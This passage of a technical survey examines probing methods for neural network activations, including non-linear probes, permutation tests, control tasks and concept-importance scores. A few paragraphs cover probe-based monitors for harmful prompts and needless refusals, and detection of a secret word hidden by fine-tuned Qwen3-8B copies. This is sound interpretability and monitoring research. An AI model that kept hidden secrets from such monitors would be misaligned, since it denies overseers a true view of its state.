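Each product multiplies the scores of two linear probes. R is the rank. A rank-1 probe has only 3d + 4 parameters, or 3,076 for 1,024 activations. One product is enough for the four animals, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Lee and Kondor call these CP probes, after the canonical polyadic decomposition of tensors.

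A rank-1 probe stays rank-1 under an affine change of coordinates, because the change alters the probe's vectors and constants but not its number of products. Keeping only a few of the terms h₁², h₁h₂ and so on also saves parameters, but the number of terms a probe needs depends on the coordinates. If h₁ becomes h₁ + h₂, the single term h₁² becomes three terms, h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂².

Strictly, low-rank probes aren't among the theorem's families either, because the sum of two rank-1 probes can have rank 2. They are stable subsets of the quadratic family, and the argument for using them relies on the affine test and their small size.

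### Synthetic tests

Lee and Kondor first tested probes on problems where they knew the minimum polynomial degree a probe would need. They hid two features, each 1 or −1, in 64 activations and trained probes to tell whether the features matched. A linear probe got 50% right and a quadratic one 100%. They then placed points around a circle with alternating labels. For every degree n from 2 to 8, a polynomial of degree n classified at least 98.5% of new points correctly, while one of degree n − 1 did no better than chance.

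Another test used a target that combined a product and a linear term. After 20 random affine changes, the researchers rewrote a trained full quadratic probe in the new coordinates, and its scores matched the old ones to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 terms failed completely when it had to keep the same 50 terms. A polynomial kernel also failed a similar transfer test, probably because of how the researchers transferred the trained probe, since a degree-2 kernel with a constant term can represent every quadratic function.

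These tests confirm the algebra. They don't measure how often networks represent concepts as products.

Retraining is another source of instability. A penalty on large weights, for example, depends on the coordinates even for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor reduced the activations of Pythia-70m to 29 dimensions and retrained every probe after each of 20 random affine changes. A rank-1 probe had a mean AUROC of 0.985 with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.969 and 0.0008 for a linear probe. A neural network with a similar number of parameters had a mean of 0.848 and a standard deviation of 0.188. Since the network family passes the affine test, its instability must come from training.

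### Subject–verb agreement

The main language experiment asks whether a subject and a verb are both singular or both plural. This is the four-animal pattern again, with matching signs in place of stripes. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical features on an annotated English corpus, then used their scores for the subject and the verb as 60 inputs to a second probe. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of Pythia:

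| Second probe | 70m | 160m | 410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Rank-1 quadratic | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The full quadratic probe overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs.

The linear baseline is a probe on the 60 scores. A linear probe on the raw activations did even worse (0.64 to 0.68), and adding products of raw activations raised this only to between 0.69 and 0.72. Much of the performance therefore came from the first round of probes, which isolated grammatical number. In a related test on the largest model, a fixed rule that thresholded the first probes' scores reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for a linear probe on the scores and 0.86 for a quadratic one.

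The experiment can't show that Pythia represents agreement. Taking each subject from a different sentence than the verb stopped the probe from using clues about the sentence, but it also meant that Pythia never processed the two words together. Pythia represented whether each word was singular or plural, and the second probe computed whether they matched.

A non-linear probe can be useful even if it does the final step of the computation itself. Lee and Kondor detected harmful compliance and needless refusals by combining a score for whether a prompt was risky with a score for whether the model refused. A rank-1 probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear one. The probe combines the two scores itself, but that may not matter to a user who needs to catch such cases.

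### Linear and non-linear probes on language models

Recent comparisons found only small differences between probes on tasks that aren't built around a product. Lee and Kondor also looked for words with three grammatical properties at once, such as plural nouns used as objects. Linear probes on the first probes' scores had an AUROC of 0.956 to 0.993. Quadratic probes scored 0.2 to 2.0 points higher, and cubic probes added at most another 0.1. The gains are consistent, but all three kinds of probe support the same conclusion, that the combination can be decoded.

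*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The probes had to identify the spatial relation in sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes were nearly perfect and matched the neural networks. This is good evidence that a linear probe is enough here, but the test was easy because the sentence names the relation, and a non-linear probe could hardly score higher than a near-perfect linear one.

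In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning left or right several times, and probed for the direction the person ended up facing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on both text and images, probe accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell in the last eight. The fall could mean that the later layers represent direction non-linearly, but Yang and colleagues report that neural-network probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments, which makes this less likely.

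The most detailed comparison is by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), who trained probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* to detect harmful prompts from activations averaged over all the words of the prompt. To build their polynomial probe, they trained an ordinary linear probe, froze it, trained a set of squared terms on top, froze those, and continued up to the fifth power, with 64 terms per power. A monitor can then compute the higher powers only when the linear part gives no clear answer.

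The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

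The fifth-degree polynomial beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. On Qwen3, the difference was roughly one of the 1,700 test prompts. On Llama 3.2, the quadratic probe did better than the fifth-degree one, so higher powers don't always help.

Oldfield and colleagues also argue that polynomials are easier to interpret than neural networks, because you can calculate how much each pair of activations adds to the score. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. The calculation is exact, but it explains little because the score is spread over so many pairs. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are hard for people to read.

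The choice of test data affected scores more than the choice of probe. On held-out prompts from the training collection, the linear and fifth-degree polynomial probes scored between 95 and 98, but on the separate test set they scored 9 to 13 points lower. For Qwen3, the fifth-degree probe scored 1.85 points higher than the linear probe on the held-out prompts, but almost none of that gain carried over to the test set.

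## Is the concept in the network or only in the probe?

In the example with four animals, a curved boundary separates the striped species, tiger and zebra, from the plain ones, lion and cow. The same boundary separates the animals with five-letter English names from the other two. The network has never encountered these names, but a kernel classifier for "has a five-letter name" would receive the same positives and negatives as one for stripes, so it would find the same region and reach the same accuracy. The layer distinguishes the species, but the grouping into striped and plain may come from the probe.

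Any flexible probe can learn a concept that the network itself doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Researchers use several controls to check for this, and each rules out a different explanation for high accuracy.

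### Ten digits in five dimensions

The digit experiment by Crabbé and van der Schaar has the same weakness as the four animals. They assigned concepts by digit rather than by image, so every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop, and every 1, 4 and 7 as having a vertical line. The curved digits are exactly those without a vertical line, so the curve and vertical-line concepts divide the digits in the same way, with the labels swapped.

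If each digit forms one cluster in the five-dimensional last hidden layer, Cover's theorem limits what a flat boundary can do. For N points in d dimensions, of which no d + 1 lie in one hyperplane, the number of ways to label them with such a boundary is:

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For the ten digits, this gives the figure mentioned earlier:

$$C(10, 5) = 2\,(1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126) = 764$$

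A flat boundary therefore fails for 260 of the 1,024 possible labellings, but a Gaussian kernel can separate the two groups in all of them. The matrix of closeness values between distinct points is always invertible, so for any labelling, some set of weights gives one group a score of +1 and the other a score of −1.

The digits 0, 4, 5 and 9 have four-letter names in English. A kernel classifier could pick out their clusters, and on new images it would be about as accurate as the network is at telling digits apart. The TCAR scores would be close to 1 for these four digits and close to 0 for the other six, almost perfectly matching the true frequencies. The CAR classifiers' high accuracy for digits and the close match between the TCAR scores and the true frequencies are therefore weak evidence that the network represents loops.

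The layer might still represent loops. A better test would label each image by whether it contains a loop. Some people write a 2 with a loop at the bottom and others don't, so a probe can't tell the two kinds apart by recognising the digit.

### Birds and heartbeats

The bird labels probably have the same problem. Crabbé and van der Schaar prepared them using another study's procedure. If all photographs of a species have identical labels, as in the concept gradient experiments, a probe can predict every attribute by recognising the species.

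For birds, this objection applies to linear probes too. With 2,048 activations and only 200 species, a flat boundary can normally separate any group of species from the rest, so either kind of probe could make a random list of species look like a concept.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the heartbeat experiment. The network learned only to label beats as normal or abnormal, while the four concepts are different kinds of abnormal beat. If a probe can tell fusion beats from other abnormal beats, it can't be using the predicted class to do so.

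The best negatives for fusion beats are other abnormal beats, because a probe that detects only abnormality would classify every fusion beat and every normal beat correctly. If 80% of the negatives were normal, such a probe would be 90% accurate without being able to tell one kind of abnormal beat from another.

The labels for the kinds of beat also had some influence on the network. Fusion beats made up only 0.7% of the training data, so Crabbé and van der Schaar added synthetic beats until the kinds were balanced. The network never received these labels, but the balancing gave it far more training examples resembling rare beats.

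### Held-out data

Testing a probe on new examples shows whether it has merely memorised the old ones. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on a ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. Each probe learned from 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes classified their training photographs perfectly, as expected with 100 points in a space of many more dimensions. Their average accuracy on new photographs was 81%.

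A random split into training and test data may not be enough if examples come in groups. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. Each copy had only one secret word, so a probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probe results can't rule this out.

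Bersia and Gaintseva also have evidence without this flaw, from an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracle was trained only on activations from the original Qwen3-8B, so it couldn't have learned to recognise the copies. When the copies trained to cooperate were giving hints about their word, the oracle named it correctly 93% of the time. The word therefore seems to be present in the activations, at least while these copies are giving hints.

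A stricter test of the probes would hold out whole copies. Each of the five words had four copies, so one could train on three and test on the fourth. For birds, one could hold out whole species, so that a classifier for white breasts couldn't succeed by learning which species have them.

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether a probe could have reached its accuracy by luck. The user shuffles the concept labels among the examples, trains a new probe, measures its accuracy, and repeats this m times. If c of the shuffled versions do at least as well as the original, the p-value is:

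$$p = \frac{c + 1}{m + 1}$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar used 100 shuffles per concept for digits and heartbeats but only 25 for birds, because the test is slow with so many activations. With 25 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/26, or about 0.038. A bird concept therefore passes the 0.05 threshold only if the original scores higher than every shuffled version, since a single failure raises p to 0.077.

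A meaningless concept has about a 1 in 26 chance of passing. If none of the 112 concepts were decodable, about four per layer would still be expected to pass. A Bonferroni correction for 112 tests would require at least 2,239 shuffles. The high accuracies in the last hidden layer are unlikely to be luck, but the test provides little evidence about a bird concept that only narrowly passes.

The "four-letter" digits would easily pass this test. The original probe can learn one label for each digit, but the new probes have nothing to learn because shuffling labels image by image breaks the link between a digit and its label.

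Shuffling labels more selectively can control for such shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

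The equivalent for digits would be to shuffle the labels among images of the same digit. This would change nothing with the existing labels, because every 8 has a loop and no 3 does.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang instead designed a task that a probe can learn only by memorising. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

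| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the random one. This makes its accuracy on the real task poor evidence about ELMo, particularly since the linear probe did almost as well, but it doesn't prove that the larger probe memorised words there. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it didn't make this one more selective.

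Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

A control task for CAR would assign random labels to whole digits or species. For the ten digits, a Gaussian kernel should learn these labels about as well as it learns the loop concept, so selectivity would be close to zero.

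Low selectivity has more than one possible cause. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that uses prompts in place of a conventional probe. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure. The paper's other results suggested the opposite, so the paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its random tag.

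High selectivity isn't conclusive either, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it indicates that the representation encodes the property. A probe for cars could be very selective even if it relied on the road beneath them, because roads would help it find cars but wouldn't help it with random labels.

### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one had a much harder time learning the concept. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the labels.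 The total length of the message is:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1})$$

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first batch, S is the number of batches, and p_i is the probability that a probe trained on the first t_i labels gives to the correct labels in the next batch.

Suppose there are 400 yes-or-no labels. The probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.5 before it has learned the concept and 0.9 afterwards, so encoding a label takes 1 bit before and 0.152 bits after. If the probe needs 50 examples to learn the concept, the message encoding all 400 labels takes about 103 bits. If it needs 200, the message takes about 230 bits, even though the final probe is just as good.

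Voita and Titov repeated the test with random tags on ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. A large neural-network probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones only 173. Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags took fewer kilobits to transmit with all ten.

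The same measure could help with the digits. Five of the ten digits have loops, and there are 126 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five. If the looped digits lie close together in the layer, a probe trained on only some of them may classify the rest correctly. The message for loops should then be shorter than for most of the other 125 divisions. A shorter message would be evidence that the network's own arrangement of the digits reflects loops, evidence that a kernel classifier's accuracy can't provide.

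### Can a probe be too good?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a concept and computing it. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and a label T:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. An imperfect probe underestimates the mutual information, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate. On this view, one should use the best probe available, however complex.

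The same argument implies that a language model's activations can't contain more information about a word's grammar than the original sentence does, because processing an input can't add information about it. They contain exactly as much if every sentence produces different activations. Mutual information therefore can't show that a network has learned anything, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves see a need for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

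A layer can make a concept easier to extract even though it can't add information. In the four-animal example, if the next layer computes h₁ × h₂, a flat boundary can classify all four species correctly instead of three. A claim that a concept is decodable should therefore specify the kind of probe and the number of examples. As the probe becomes more flexible, asking whether it can decode the concept becomes closer to asking whether the input contains the concept.

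### Raw inputs and untrained networks

If a probe works just as well on the raw input, its success on a hidden layer doesn't show that the network has done anything useful. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar comparison in eleven languages, between BERT and a baseline that used only the identity of each word, not the rest of the sentence. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, it beat the baseline in every language they analysed, but by 12% at most.

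This control would be useful for the prostate cancer grades. Suppose the network receives the two numbers in a Gleason score as yes-or-no inputs, with a separate input for each possible value of each number. A linear probe on these inputs can't identify grade 4 (a sum of 8) perfectly. Its outputs for 4+4 and 3+5 (both grade 4) add up to the same total as its outputs for 3+4 and 4+5 (neither grade 4), so the first two outputs can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it.

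However, a linear probe that checks for a 4 in both places would misclassify only the patients with 3+5 or 5+3, who are less common than those with 4+4. It might therefore be about as accurate as the probe on the hidden layer, even though it doesn't use the network.

An untrained network shows how much a layer's structure contributes before it learns anything. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. They then compared probes on the embeddings, on the first random layer, and on the first layer of the trained model:

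| | Embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Part of speech, message length (kilobits) | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Type of phrase, message length (kilobits) | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |

The random layer beats the embeddings because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. Training this layer raised part-of-speech accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, but the shorter message shows that training also made the tags easier to learn.

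The Othello experiments passed this test convincingly, because the non-linear probe of Li and colleagues did far worse on an untrained network. If the probe had been computing the board from the moves by itself, we would expect a smaller difference. Training a probe on the raw moves would be a useful further check, since the untrained network's random layers may make the moves harder to use.

### Misleading concept sets

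A probe can pass all these controls and still have learned the wrong concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tried CAR on a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The concept was "contains a positive adjective". They trained the probe on 90 sentences with such adjectives and 90 without. The sentences without them came from a collection of poems. The probe was 87% accurate on 60 new sentences.

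Poems differ from ordinary prose in vocabulary, rhythm and subject, so the classifier may have learned to recognise poetry. The test set was built the same way as the training set, so testing on it wouldn't show this. It was also small, so 52 correct answers out of 60 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76 to 93%. Better negatives would be the same sentences with neutral adjectives, such as "a recent film" in place of "a wonderful film". One could also test the existing classifier on cheerful poems and on prose without positive adjectives.

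Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that a probe can do well without learning its concept. For each of their 148 objects, they collected 50 photographs that didn't contain the object but that the original probe had classified as containing it. They then trained a second linear probe with these false positives in place of real positive examples. Its average accuracy on the same task was 74%, compared with 81% for the original probe. Guessing would give 50%, so the second probe kept about three quarters of the original probe's advantage over guessing.

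Visualisations suggested that the standard probe for cars was using roads and vegetation, and that the one for buildings was often using the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps to detect sky. Probes trained with outlines of the objects depended less on the background.

The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough to establish what a probe has learned. It is less clear how much of the standard probes' accuracy came from the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues selected the false positives using the original probe, so the second probe was bound to resemble it somewhat. Some of these photographs may also have contained objects that look like the target. The study covers only linear probes. A more flexible probe could combine background clues in more ways, so it needs at least as much checking.

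### A checklist for non-linear claims

Someone who wants to claim that a network represents a concept non-linearly could take these steps in order:

1. Check whether the class determines the concept label. If it does, label individual examples or choose another concept, because the later steps can't fully make up for this.
2. Take the positives and negatives from the same source, and match them for style, background and anything else that might give the answer away.
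3. Hold out whole groups, such as species, patients or fine-tuned copies of a model, before training the probe.
4. Train a linear and a non-linear probe with equal care, including the same amount of tuning. If their accuracies on held-out data are the same within the margin of error, there is no case for a non-linear claim.
5. Run a permutation test with enough shuffles for the number of concepts. If a group predicts the label, shuffle within groups.
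6. Give each class or word a random label and train both probes again. If the non-linear probe's lead is just as large on random labels, its lead on the real concept is weak evidence.
7. Train the same non-linear probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained network with the same design. It should do clearly worse on both.
8. Compare how many examples the probe needs for the concept and for random groupings of the same size.
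9. Test the probe on examples that have the concept without its usual surroundings, such as a car indoors, and on the surroundings without the concept, such as an empty road.

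## Do the scores show how much a concept matters to a prediction?

A probe for stripes can pass every check in the previous section even if the network never uses stripes to recognise zebras. TCAR scores don't show whether it does, because they don't depend on the prediction. Concept gradients measure only how the prediction responds to a tiny change in the activations.

### A score without a readout

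The TCAR formula doesn't use the readout l, and the classes in it come from the true labels rather than the network's predictions. Replacing the readout with one that labels every picture "cow" would therefore leave the TCAR score for zebras and stripes unchanged.

Crabbé and van der Schaar call a concept important for an example if the example's activations lie in a cluster of positives. TCAR measures importance in this sense, but that doesn't explain why the network predicted "zebra".

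A more accurate probe wouldn't help, because it would only bring the score closer to the share of zebras with visible stripes, which anyone could find by looking at the photographs. A network that relies on stripes and one that relies on the mane could both get that score.

The saliency maps have the same limitation, because the density they explain doesn't involve the readout either.

### Adding the readout back

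Crabbé and van der Schaar's dot product brings the readout back by using the gradient of the density as a local CAV:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla \rho(h) \cdot \nabla l_k(h)$$

This score does change with the readout, and it is zero if the readout ignores the layer. It also has the same sign as a concept gradient that uses the density as its concept function q, since the concept gradient is the same dot product divided by ‖∇ρ‖². But the appendix that introduces the score includes no test of it.

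The four-animal example suggests that it would need one. Take the density from before, with γ = 1, and let the tiger score be h₁ + h₂. Here are three invented tigers, all inside the region for stripes:

| Activations | Density | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1) | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.30 | −0.60 |

The middle tiger has the same activations as the example tiger in the concept set, so it is very close to the peak of the density. The gradient there is nearly zero, so the most typical tiger gets a sensitivity close to zero. The third tiger lies beyond the peak. Moving it further out raises the tiger score but lowers the density, because it moves away from the example, so its sensitivity is negative. If real tigers were scattered evenly around the example, nearly half would get a negative sensitivity.

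The density measures how closely a picture resembles the examples, and a more striped picture doesn't always resemble them more. The concept function q = h₁ × h₂ keeps rising towards the corner, and its dot products for the three tigers are 1, 2 and 3.

### Present or important?

The main tests of both methods measured how well they find concepts that are present. Bai and colleagues describe the bird photographs as having "ground truth concept importance", but the labels record only which attributes each bird has.

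A network might identify a species by its bill alone and ignore its white breast, but both tests would count a score of zero for the white breast as a mistake. A lookup table of species and their attributes would get top marks on both tests, even though it contains no information about any network.

Finding that an absent concept matters also doesn't count as a success in these tests. A network may label a picture "horse" partly because the picture has no stripes, but "striped" isn't among the attributes of a horse.

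Bai and colleagues also ran CG on Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using 60 visible attributes as concepts. They listed the ten most important concepts for randomly chosen photographs and found no contradictions between the concepts and the animals. This check has the same weakness, because a concept can describe an animal correctly without influencing the prediction.

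Their test with two sine curves, though easy, used a better yardstick, because it compared the scores with the true effect of each concept.

### Coloured bars

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested the linear method on a network whose task did not depend on one of the concepts. They used noisy black images of 100 × 100 pixels, each with a red or green bar that was either vertical or horizontal. Colour and orientation were independent. A small three-layer network learned to predict the orientation and classified every test image correctly.

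Recolouring the bar in an image changed the model's predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, which confirmed that the model ignored colour.

Linear probes nevertheless decoded both colour and orientation with a perfect AUROC on new images in all three layers. TCAV gave colour a statistically significant score in two of the three layers. Colour's apparent influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. Schrouff and colleagues compared the scores with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, and corrected for testing several layers and concepts.

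They also trained a second network to predict the colour. In that network, the probes for orientation had an AUROC of only 59%, 54% and 51% in the three layers, where guessing would give 50%. So one network kept a concept it didn't need, while the other almost completely lost one. Finding a concept in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the network needs it.

The TCAV score went wrong because it counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their size. Suppose a layer has one activation for orientation, h₁, and one for colour, h₂, and the readout is l = h₁, so colour has no effect on it. If the CAV for colour is tilted slightly, to about (0.01, 1), the derivative is 0.01 for every image. Every sign is then positive, and the TCAV score is 1. A CAV trained on a different sample might be (−0.01, 1), which gives a score of 0. In experiments by Schrouff and colleagues, the scores of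 irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 in this way from one sample to the next instead of settling near 0.5.

### Measuring size as well as sign

Schrouff and colleagues therefore propose a score that keeps the size of the effect, called integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). It compares the activations with a baseline, such as those of a black image, and estimates how much of the change in the prediction comes from movement along the CAV. In one version, the baseline is the same activations moved back along the CAV by a distance λ:

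$$\text{ICS}_k = l_k(h) - l_k(h - \lambda v)$$

For the network that predicts orientation, the ICS for orientation was about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones, and the ICS for colour was close to zero.

They repeated the comparison on photographs in which one of ten kinds of object had been pasted onto one of ten kinds of scene. One network was trained to name the object and another to name the scene, so each concept mattered to only one network. They subtracted each concept's score in the network where it didn't matter from its score in the network where it did. With TCAV, the ideal difference is 0.5, because the two scores should be 1 and 0.5. In the last layer of a ResNet50, the median differences for six concepts were all close to either 0 or 1. A difference of 0 means that TCAV gave the concept the same score in both networks, even though it mattered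 to only one.

The ICS differences in that layer were between 0.73 and 0.92, where larger is better. In the earliest layer reported, the differences were at most 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero for five of the six concepts. The result also depends on λ, because no concept seems to matter if λ is too small and every direction seems to matter if it is too large.

The choice of score can change whether a classifier appears to rely on race or gender. For an image classifier's "basketball" label, the TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, hoop, jersey and floor, but also 0.91 for perceived race and 0.85 for perceived gender. The ICS for race and gender was indistinguishable from that of meaningless directions. Schrouff and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

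They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People without any explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw concept scores for the whole class and 82% for those who also saw scores for each picture. Many of the pictures were borderline, which may have made the class scores less useful than usual.

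### Why a better probe doesn't fix this

The linear probes for colour were already perfect, so a curved boundary couldn't have improved them. Counting the signs of concept gradients would also hide how small the gradients are. With q = h₂ + 0.01h₁ and l = h₁, the concept gradient is about 0.01 for every image, so every sign is positive and the class score is 1. Averaging the gradients instead would give a small score, about 0.01.

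Direct evidence also shows that a non-linear probe can give the wrong sign. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in captioned photographs. The captions were always correct during training, so no dog had the caption "cat". They tested the network on all four combinations of animal and caption, and computed the derivative of the "dog" score in the direction of the concept "cat caption".

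The derivative was positive for every picture, when it should have been negative. Replacing the linear concept classifier with a non-linear one gave a similar result. The non-linear classifier started as a copy of the readout, as Bai and colleagues' q does, so CG would also have had the wrong sign.

The paper doesn't explain the wrong sign. The step may have made the activations more like those of captioned pictures in general, which could have raised the score for both animals.

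A non-linear probe did help in an earlier layer in the same study, where it recovered the relationship between the captions and the predictions but a linear probe could not. So a non-linear probe can detect a concept that a linear one misses, but the user still has to choose a suitable measure of importance.

### Necessary or sufficient?

"Stripes matter to the zebra label" could mean that a small increase in stripedness raises the zebra score, which is what TCAV and CG measure. It could also mean that stripes are necessary for the prediction (the network never predicts "zebra" without them) or sufficient for it (the network always predicts "zebra" when they are present).

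*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) defines measures of how much a concept matters to a prediction that don't use the activations. Let c(x) be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it isn't, and let ŷ(x) be 1 if the network predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't. The measure must be a sum over examples, stay the same when one example is split into two identical ones that share its probability, and be higher when c and ŷ agree. Three averages meet these requirements.

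Suppose there are 100 photographs, of 20 zebras, 10 tigers and 70 plain animals, and the network identifies the zebras perfectly. The table compares stripes with a useless concept, "shows an animal", which is present in every photograph:

| Measure | Formula | Stripes | Shows an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | average of c when ŷ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | average of ŷ when c = 1 | 0.33 | −0.6 |
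| Symmetric | average of c × ŷ | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Stripes are necessary for the prediction here but not sufficient, because tigers have them too. The useless concept is just as necessary, so a necessity score means little without knowing how common the concept is overall.

TCAR is almost the same as the necessity measure. Computing necessity with the predicted class instead of the true one, and taking c from the CAR classifier, gives 2 × TCAR − 1. This change would make the score depend on the readout, but it would still measure how often the concept and the prediction occur together, not whether one affects the other.

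Feng and colleagues also conclude that TCAV measures necessity, but their theorem covers only a narrow case. It uses the average derivative instead of counting how many derivatives are positive, applies only to the last layer, and scales all activations to length one. It also requires the network to predict the class only when the activations point in almost the same direction as the readout's weights. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the two directions must be within about 3 degrees of each other. A TCAV score and a necessity score can therefore differ in most networks.

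Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili measure necessity and sufficiency with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For necessity, they choose a threshold t and calculate two shares:

- P is the share of pictures with a class probability above t whose concept probability is above 1 − t.
- R is the share of pictures with a concept probability below 1 − t whose class probability is below t.

They combine these as 2PR/(P + R) and average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Swapping the class and the concept gives sufficiency, and using the probability that the concept is absent gives two negative versions. In the test with all four combinations of animal and caption, the score for "a dog prediction requires the absence of a cat caption" was 0.96, so this method correctly identified the relationship, unlike the derivatives.

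That test is better evidence of influence than a test on ordinary photographs would be, because it separated the captions from the animals. But it isn't conclusive, because a concept classifier that starts as a copy of the readout may respond to the animal as well as the caption.

An unrelated concept can also score well above 0.5. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili prove that it scores 0.5, but only if both probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many classifiers give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a concept is present in 90% of pictures and such a network predicts the class for 10%, regardless of the concept, then P, R and the necessity score are all 0.9.

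### Complete sets of concepts

Some concepts matter only in combination. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore score a whole set of concepts at once. They reduce each picture's activations to its scores on the listed concepts, train a small network to rebuild activations from those scores, and pass the result to the original readout. The completeness of the set is:

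$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{network}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The three terms are the accuracy with the rebuilt activations, the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy of the original network. If they are 70%, 10% and 90%, the completeness is 0.75.

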